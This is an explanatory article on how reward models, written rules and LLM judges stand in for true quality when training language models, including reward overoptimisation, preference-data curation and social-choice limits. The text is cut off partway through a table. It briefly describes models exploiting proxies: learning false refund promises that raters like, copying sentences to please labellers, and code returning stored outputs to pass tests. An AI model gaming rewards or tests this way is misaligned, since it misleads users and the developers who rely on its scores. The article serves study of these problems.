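# Reward models, written rules and model judges as proxies for the true reward

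## What a reward signal does in training a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict text from the web and other large collections. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but a pretrained model only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this later training uses a reward, a number that represents how good a response is.

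The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the whole text the model produces. The policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this number is typically given only at the end of a response, with zero for every earlier token, so a single score covers the whole response.

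Suppose an electronics shop uses a language model to answer customers, and a customer writes that a tablet bought six weeks ago no longer charges and asks for a refund. The shop gives refunds for 30 days and repairs faulty devices free of charge for two years. Reply A explains that the refund period is over and tells the customer how to send the tablet in for a free repair. Reply B is longer and warmer, apologises twice, and promises a full refund that the shop will not pay. In a typical training step, the model produces several replies to one prompt and the reward function scores them. The training algorithm then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

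Before training with a reward, a language model usually learns to reproduce good human-written responses token by token. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that this method doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the example. A reward can distinguish them if it measures the right thing.

### Why developers need a substitute for quality

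A program can grade responses to some tasks, for example by checking a sum or running code against tests, but it can't grade most of what people ask for this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the prompts that customers had sent to an early OpenAI model and found that about 57 percent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, compared with about 18 percent for classification and question answering. One of their illustrative prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and nobody has a formula for grading such a story.

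Formulas for quality do exist in narrower fields, but they work poorly. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary written by a human. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with human labellers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but on only about 50 percent, the level of chance, for comparisons between the better summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

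Asking people is better, though people disagree too. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. In an earlier project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the same best text out of four about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. They wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their questions had no "unambiguous ground truth". Some summaries may still be better than others, but a single human label is a noisy measurement, and labels are expensive to collect if a training run needs millions of scores.

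### The objective and its solution

Whatever the source of the reward, the usual training objective has two terms. The first is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for distance from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. With x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the developer looks for the policy that will

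maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E denotes the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. The developer chooses β, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence.

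Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in the responses and to keep the policy near text on which the reward is still accurate. In their experiments it also helped define the task, because labellers judged only the style of a passage and the penalty kept the passage coherent. They found that training runs with the same β could finish at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target distance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent work omits the penalty where the reward comes from fixed rules.

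The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof that π_r is optimal starts from the objective for a single prompt, which is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Substituting the formula for π_r turns this into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π_r.

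The smaller β is, the further a given difference in reward moves the model from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives reply A 80 percent of the time and reply B 20 percent, and the reward function scores A at 1 and B at 2. With β = 1, the odds of B rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its share goes from 20 to 40 percent. With β = 10, its share rises only to 22 percent. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the model almost always produces B.

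In this formula, adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels it, so only differences in reward between responses matter. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward. The formula does not provide a way to produce responses, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

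Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward, and it needs no training of the policy. One samples N responses from the reference policy, scores each of them, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example above, best-of-4 returns reply B whenever at least one of the four samples is B, which happens 59 percent of the time; best-of-16 returns it 97 percent of the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the method's KL divergence from the reference policy, which suits long responses, where two samples are practically never the same. The divergence is about 0.6 for N = 4, 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. It grows only with the logarithm of N, while each answer requires generating all N samples. This is often worthwhile for experiments, since one set of samples can be used to compare many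 reward functions.

### Three sources of reward

Yang and colleagues sort the rewards now in use into learned models, written rules and language models acting as judges. All three can score the two replies to the customer with the tablet, and they may disagree.

A fitted reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit the network so that the logistic function of the difference between the two scores predicts the chance that a person prefers one response to the other (the Bradley-Terry model). The scores of 1 for reply A and 2 for reply B could come from such a network, which would then be predicting that a labeller prefers B 73 percent of the time. Preferring B is an easy mistake for a labeller who has never seen the shop's terms and sees only that one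 reply refuses a request and the other kindly grants it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in their data, since their labellers had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user had intended.

Written rules replace the labeller with explicit conditions. In mathematics, as Ackermann and colleagues describe, one rule typically checks that the final answer is correct and another that it is in the required format. The customer's question has no final answer to check, so the shop's developer has to choose conditions that tend to accompany a good reply. The program might add one point if the reply mentions the repair warranty, add another if it is under 100 words, and subtract two if it contains the phrase "full refund" when the purchase is more than 30 days old. Reply A then scores 2 and reply B scores −2. The ranking is right this time, but the program would not penalise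 a reply that promises to "return every penny".

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and a description of what to look for, then writes a verdict from which a program extracts the score. It can recognise a promised refund in any wording, and it can weigh factual criteria alongside softer ones such as clarity. A judge with the shop's terms in its instructions might give reply A nine points out of ten and reply B three. Without those terms, it lacks the same information as the uninformed labeller and may well rank B first.

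### True, proxy and gold reward

All these scores stand in for what the shop cares about, which is whether the reply gets the customer what the shop owes them without leaving them with a false belief. The true reward, r*, is the function that would measure how good a response is by that standard. Nobody can observe it. Rafailov and colleagues introduce r* as a latent reward "which we do not have access to". Ackermann and colleagues also assume that a true reward exists, but they train on a proxy reward, a term they apply to reward models, rules and LLM judges alike. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

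The exact solution given earlier shows how replacing the true reward r* with a reward model r changes the trained policy. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) writes the formula with r* in place of r, which gives the policy a developer would get from a perfect reward. Suppose the true reward is 2 for reply A and −1 for reply B. With β = 1, the ideal policy would promise the refund about 1 percent of the time, whereas the policy trained on the fitted reward model promises it 40 percent of the time. In general, the trained policy's probability for a response divided by the ideal policy's is proportional to exp((r − r*)/β), so a smaller β magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. In the example, the odds of reply B are about 55 times too high, and halving β makes them about 3,000 times too high.

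Human labels are not the true reward either. Ziegler and colleagues warned that when the same group of labellers supplies the training data and then judges the result, a good score shows that the model has fitted those labellers, but not whether their judgments capture what matters. It also matters whose standard r* expresses. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

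Because r* can't be observed, it is hard to measure how wrong a proxy is. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward, the score of a strong model, in place of the true reward. Their gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of people. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90 percent of these labels, then optimised against a small model and recorded the gold model's score at each stage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

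In the shop example, a large reward model would replace the manager, and a small one would learn from its judgments. If the small model favoured reply B while the large one favoured A, the experimenter could track the gap between their scores through training. If the large model also favoured B, the experimenter would count the result as a success. A gold reward measures how well the small model copies the large one, but misses any error the large model shares with the people who trained it. Gao and colleagues also labelled the response with the higher gold score as better every time, which made their labels less noisy than any human data.

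### Origins, 2017 to 2022

Learning from human preferences began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with Atari games and simulated robots. They reasoned that nobody knows how to write down a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg, and that a person cannot score thousands of hours of a robot's attempts. So they asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained the agent on that function. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

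Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, already using the KL penalty. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough, and people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the results, but the researchers suspected that some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case training had rewarded the model for passing that test.

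Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers more closely the following year. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summarization to instructions in general. To train their model, InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked sets of four to nine model responses. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data showed much the same preferences, so the gain did not come only from fitting the tastes of particular individuals. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences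 in data collection.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert now describes preference training as one of three parts of post-training, between imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

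## Reward models fitted to large sets of human preferences

A fitted reward model extends a limited number of human comparisons to the far larger number of responses that a training run produces.

### From prompts to a fitted score

The developer starts by choosing prompts, because a reward model is most reliable on requests like those in its data. The electronics shop could use its own customers' messages, but a general assistant needs far more variety. Even very large collections can be lopsided. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs for a family of openly released reward models. About 40 percent of the prompts seek information and 33 percent concern programming, but only a little over 4 percent involve creative writing or brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues had classified more than half of their customers' prompts as open-ended writing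 or brainstorming. The two papers classify prompts differently, but probably not differently enough to explain that gap.

Next, the developer samples two or more responses to each prompt, often from several language models. Ranking several responses saves reading time, since a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, and Lambert notes that a network overfits if they are shuffled through the dataset as though they were independent. Developers usually prevent this by putting all of a prompt's pairs in the same training batch and averaging their losses.

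Annotators then mark the better response in each pair. In the Skywork project, each pair took them between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. Before fitting the reward model, developers discard broken and duplicate records and any pair whose prompt overlaps with a benchmark they plan to test it on.

A language model's output layer turns the network's vector at each position in the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this layer with a scalar head, which computes a single weighted sum of the vector's entries. The head uses the vector at the last token of the response because the network has processed the whole prompt and response only at that point.

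Fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Write y_c for the response that the annotator chose, y_r for the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic function. The model assumes that

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The two replies about the broken tablet have scores of 1 for A and 2 for B, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the annotator chooses B and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the annotator chooses A. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Each label pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the probability the network gave the opposite label, so a vote for B widens the gap with a strength of 0.269 and a vote for A narrows it with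 a strength of 0.731. The pushes balance when 73.1 percent of the votes go to B.

For an isolated pair of responses, the loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose one over the other. If annotators are unanimous, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Developers limit this overfitting mainly by stopping training early. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train on the data only once.

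### What the scores can and cannot express

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 101 and 102 give the same loss as scores of 1 and 2. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, that level may vary arbitrarily from one prompt to the next. This doesn't affect the ideal policy described earlier, which also depends only on differences within a prompt. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to withhold every response below a fixed score, because the same score can mean different things for different prompts.

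The gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently annotators prefer one to the other, and doesn't directly measure how much better it is. Suppose two replies differ only in a misspelt word and 95 percent of annotators pick the one without the error. The fitted gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Now suppose one reply in another pair makes a false promise. If half of the annotators don't notice that it is false and like the promise, the votes may split evenly, which gives a gap of zero. Training a policy on these scores would strongly favour correct spelling without discouraging false promises.

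Some developers have tried to include the strength of each preference in training. Meta trained the reward model for its language model Llama 2 with a loss that subtracts a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores before applying the logistic function. In Lambert's example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3, and the chosen response must score more than 3 points higher before the function gives it a probability above one half of being preferred. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. Most projects still reduce every judgment to a chosen and a rejected response.

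### What makes preference data broad

Preference data are broad if they cover many kinds of request, responses from many models and judgments from many people. The loss directly constrains the reward model's scores only for responses in the dataset. Its scores for unfamiliar kinds of response are extrapolations, and a policy may well start to produce such responses during training.

Developers get preference data from four main sources. Paid annotators compare answers, usually following written instructions. Visitors to public sites such as Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and vote for one of two answers from unnamed models. Chatbot users give feedback in their follow-up messages. Language models can also label pairs in place of people, which is cheap and now very common.

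These sources produce different reward models. Liu and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to each of nearly forty public datasets and tested the results on seven benchmarks, most of which ask for the better of two or more responses. The network fitted to about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting further votes from that site, with 69 percent accuracy. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small errors regardless of style, it scored 58 percent, while most of the others scored around 70. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, a much narrower set, produced the weakest model. It correctly predicted only 42 percent of the Arena votes, fewer than random guessing would.

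A reward model fitted to all the datasets simply pooled together averaged 68.9 across the benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the model fitted to the best single dataset.

### Curating public data

The Skywork project studied how useful a large, messy pool of preference pairs could be after cleaning. The 40 million pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both in over 99 percent of them. The team curated the pairs in two stages.

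In the first stage, a language model wrote a brief for each pair, covering the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good response would contain and how to choose between the two responses. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked briefs and labelled pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final judgment themselves. They would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months.

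These human labels guided a much larger volume of automatic labelling. The team fitted a reward model to pairs labelled by language models, then tested it on the human-verified pairs. For each verified pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool, and for each it got right with 75 percent confidence, they retrieved two. Several language models, given similar human-verified examples in their instructions, then labelled the new pairs, and the cycle repeated. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

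The second stage used no human labour. The team fitted another reward model to the human-verified pairs alone and kept a public pair only if its original label agreed with that model and also with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs remained. The best reward model fitted to these pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, a 70-billion-parameter one.

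The team also reversed the labels of pairs from the rejected pool and added them to the data, which raised the average to 88.6. Many of the public labels were therefore probably the wrong way round. In a check on random samples, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels the filter had kept and 92 percent of those it had reversed.

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the process mattered. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set gave almost no improvement. In a controlled test of the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score and filtering by people added 2.3. The human contribution itself depended on the working conditions:

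| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| The brief as well | 72.1 |
| The brief, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Most of the gain came from giving annotators a way to find out which response was correct. Annotators who saw only the text added little, like the labeller who judged the tablet replies without the shop's terms.

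Benchmark accuracy only loosely predicts how well a policy trained on a reward model's scores will perform, but in this case the more accurate reward model also produced the better policy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average to 40.9, while training with Skywork's previous reward model of similar size lowered it to 31.6.

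Part of this success may come from leaving out hard cases. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded a pair if they could not tell which response was better. About three quarters of the pairs were classed as objective, and a similar share as having low controversy. The annotators also followed a guideline for each pair instead of their own taste, an approach the team acknowledges may miss minority preferences.

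### Learning from users' reactions

Another way to broaden the data is to use what people write after receiving an answer. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They sampled 10,000 follow-up messages and had a language model classify them. About 82 percent contained no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

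To get more positive examples, the researchers counted an engaged follow-up question as mild approval. They sorted reactions into rejection, correction of an error, engagement and explicit satisfaction, numbered these from 1 to 4, and dropped the messages that remained neutral. This left 186,000 rated responses. Each response has its own rating, so the method doesn't need pairs of responses. The network estimates the probabilities that the rating exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the reward is one plus their sum. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets a reward of 2.6.

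Ratings of this kind also make scores comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot do. On 948 held-out responses from WildChat, the new model was much better than models fitted to pairs at distinguishing responses users liked from those they disliked. The test somewhat favours the new model because the researchers prepared the test and training data in much the same way. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave a better reward model.

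User feedback is unreliable in some predictable cases because users react to what they can see. For example, people who ask for something dangerous tend to complain when the chatbot refuses. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the data. This small correction moved the reward model a long way towards favouring refusal. Its accuracy at favouring a proper refusal was 29 percent without the correction and 90 percent with it. When the request was harmless and the right response was to help, accuracy was 97 percent without the correction and 72 percent with it. The researchers give this drawback less attention.

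A factual error is harder to correct when the user can't detect it. A customer who is promised a refund in reply B would probably write back with thanks, while one who receives reply A would probably object. Under in-use feedback, the false promise would then score 4 and the accurate answer 1.

### Length and style

A reward model also learns its annotators' habits. Suppose that, when two responses are equally good, people choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. The fitted model gives the longer response a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy formula divides this bonus by β, so with β = 0.1 the bonus multiplies the odds of the longer response by 1.5^10, or about 58.

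RM-Bench measures this kind of bias by holding content fixed and varying style. The correct and incorrect responses are equally well presented at its normal level, while the incorrect one has better style at its hard level. The leading open model before Skywork's new release, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 80 percent at the normal level and 54 percent at the hard level. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters dropped from 72 to 42 percent, so it picked the incorrect response more than half the time when that response had better style.

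Better data reduce the problem. The new Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 95 and 87 percent. The smallest model fitted to the same data, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 78 to 55 percent, so model size also matters. The larger WildReward model scored 78 and 70 percent, a small drop for a model built without comparisons. Peng and colleagues suggest that users in real conversations complain about answers that are long and wrong.

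It is hard to tell how much an ordinary preference label depends on surface features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, fitted ten language models to HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's annotators compared chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured how well each model's scores separated chosen from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model reached 0.74 from the text alone. When the models were also given four features of each response (its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal), the best reached 0.84. Some of these features legitimately affect quality, and each had only a weak effect alone. The result still illustrates how a reward model can get better at predicting annotators' choices partly by giving more weight to their habits.

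### When annotators disagree

The tablet replies have a correct ranking because the shop's terms determine which one is accurate. Other comparisons depend on what the reader wants. Suppose the shop collects comparisons of three answers to a question about setting up a printer. Answer A is two sentences long, B adds numbered steps, and C is three pages long. Sixty percent of the annotators want a quick answer and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent need instructions and rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

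| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, and 60 percent prefer A to C. Yet if every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. With A's score set to 0, B scores about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, although 60 percent actually prefer A.

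A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't always reproduce the observed win rates for every pair of answers. At the minimum of the loss, the upward and downward pushes on each answer's score cancel out, which requires the answer's average predicted win rate to equal its average observed win rate. An answer with a higher average therefore always gets a higher score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for any hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Ranking answers by their average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, so a developer who chooses this loss also chooses that rule for combining the annotators' preferences.

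The developer also influences the result by choosing which pairs to show. If the comparison between A and B makes up more than half of the printer data, A moves into first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Annotators can influence the ranking too, because the Borda count rewards some false reports. Suppose the 60 percent claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, pretending to prefer three pages to a list of steps. B's average win rate would drop to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A, the answer the majority wants, would come first with 0.6.

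Whether A or B should rank higher depends on how strongly people prefer one to the other, which the rankings don't record. Suppose each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and a 60% majority prefers A. If the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, B has the higher average value, 0.94 against 0.60. If the majority instead values B at only 0.1 and the minority values A at 0.9, A has the higher average, 0.96 against 0.46. Both populations can produce the same rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method that uses only such comparisons, however many, can always recover the order of average values.

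The fit does recover the order of average values if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but the shared needs of a group violate it. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to low-income students, but training on the fitted reward leads the chatbot to leave it out.

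*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the outcome can become. It assumes that each user assigns responses values between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so users choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. A parameter s (β in the paper) sets how sharply choices follow values. At s = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. The paper defines distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

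If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2. At s = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so every method gets only about 39 percent of the achievable value for some population, even with unlimited data. The standard procedure does worse, with a distortion of at least about s when there is no limit on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with s, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons, though no actual user need share those tastes.

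These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply whose title calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner".

The disagreement also affects what r*, the true reward, can mean. For the tablet question, the shop's obligations determine the true reward, however people vote. For the printer question, the true reward could be the average value to users or the value to a particular group, and the comparisons alone can't determine either. Someone has to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them before there is a single true reward for the proxy to approximate.

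### Alternatives to a single score

One way to handle disagreement is to represent it in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the network output a distribution of values for each response, described for example by a mean and a variance. Answer A to the printer question should then get a wide spread and B a narrower one. A developer who wants to avoid responses that some people find very bad can train on a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean.

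They tested this on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model fitted to all the data did so in 25 percent of cases. One version of the distributional model improved on this only when they used its distribution cautiously. It favoured the harmful response in 13 percent of cases when they used the lowest percentile, but in 32 percent when they used the average. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent either way, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

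A distribution still does not show who holds which view. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that such models average over annotators separately for each response, and so ignore that each person's preferences persist across comparisons. Developers could fit a separate reward to each group, which would let the shop send short answers to one kind of customer and steps to another. To do this, they would need to know which group each annotator and customer belongs to. Preference datasets often lack this information, and Gölz and colleagues point out that it can't be inferred from a single anonymous comparison per person.

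Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, gives up the scalar reward and the Bradley-Terry assumption. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer to the other's, and looks for a policy that no opponent can beat on average. In the printer example it chooses A, which wins 60 percent of the time against either alternative. It can also handle preferences that run in a circle. If three groups of equal size rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each answer beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts that people will split evenly between any two, while the Nash solution produces each answer a third of the time. DPO is not an example of this approach because it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and in the analysis by Gölz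 and colleagues it has the same distortion as the standard procedure.

Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about s/2, regardless of how the developer samples the pairs or which reference policy they use. But where the majority barely prefers A and the minority has no use for it, the Borda winner B serves people better on average. The Nash solution also always gives customers who need instructions the two-sentence answer, their last choice, unless the prompt shows what they need.

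## Rewards from written rules and checkable conditions

A rule-based reward scores responses against written conditions, so it suits cases where someone can say in advance what a good response must or must not do. Annotators who don't know the shop's terms will train a reward model to favour the false refund promise, but the shop's manager knows the terms and could write them down as conditions.

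### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rules are conditions that a program can check. The people who assemble the training problems supply a correct answer, a required format or unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Such a check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Wang and Xiong (2025) recount in *AUTORULE* that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on two such rules instead of a learned reward model. One rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded placing the reasoning between designated tags.

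These checks miss whatever a program can't compute. A wrong argument can lead to a right answer, and code that returns a stored output for each test input passes every test.

A behaviour policy is a set of general instructions that a developer writes for whole classes of request. ("Policy" has its everyday meaning here, not the model being trained.) The shop's behaviour policy might forbid any reply that promises a refund after 30 days. A language model checks each response against the policy. But general instructions can't list what a good answer to a particular question contains.

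A rubric fills that gap with a list of criteria for a single prompt. Experts sometimes write rubrics, but a language model usually writes the ones used in training, because each new prompt needs its own rubric. Another language model then checks the response against each criterion. A rubric can require specific facts, but it gives no credit for a good point that its writer didn't foresee.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exact-answer check is mathematically a rubric with one criterion. In practice, the two differ in the checker. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rubric rewards are interpretable but, unlike program checks, can't be verified deterministically.

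### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

The best-documented early use of a behaviour policy as a reward comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely while still answering harmless ones. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI had used the method since GPT-4's launch.

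Human safety labels had caused problems. For example, when ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Earlier methods that used language models as labellers gave them broad guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful response, and let them decide what counts as harm. VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* quotes the argument that people can't follow such an instruction either, and that once developers make it specific enough, they have written the same rules they would give a model.

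The team's example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned each request one of three ideal responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for self-harm requests, also acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous.

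The team then broke the policy into 21 propositions, true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user. They had observed that language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they apply a long policy. For each proposition, a grader model answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, written φ_i. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand to tune the grader's instructions, the largest grader was right about 94 percent of the time and the smallest 44 percent.

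Further features give the probability that the response as a whole belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The program gets these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results to add up to one. The score is a weighted sum of all the features, which the team added to the score of a reward model fitted only to judgments of helpfulness:

R_total(x, y) = R_model(x, y) + Σ w_i φ_i(x, y)

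To fit the weights w_i, the team needed responses whose correct ranking was already known. They had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. For each pair of responses that the policy ranks, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

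This is called a hinge loss, and it falls to zero once the better response scores at least one point higher. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type would have been enough.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website. One reply apologises and declines, another declines with a long lecture on the user's morals, and a third provides the code. The table shows a simplified version with four propositions and three classes. The probabilities and reward-model scores are invented. The class weights are 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed. Mu and colleagues set these weights by hand to compare with fitted weights.

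| | Polite refusal | Lecture | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
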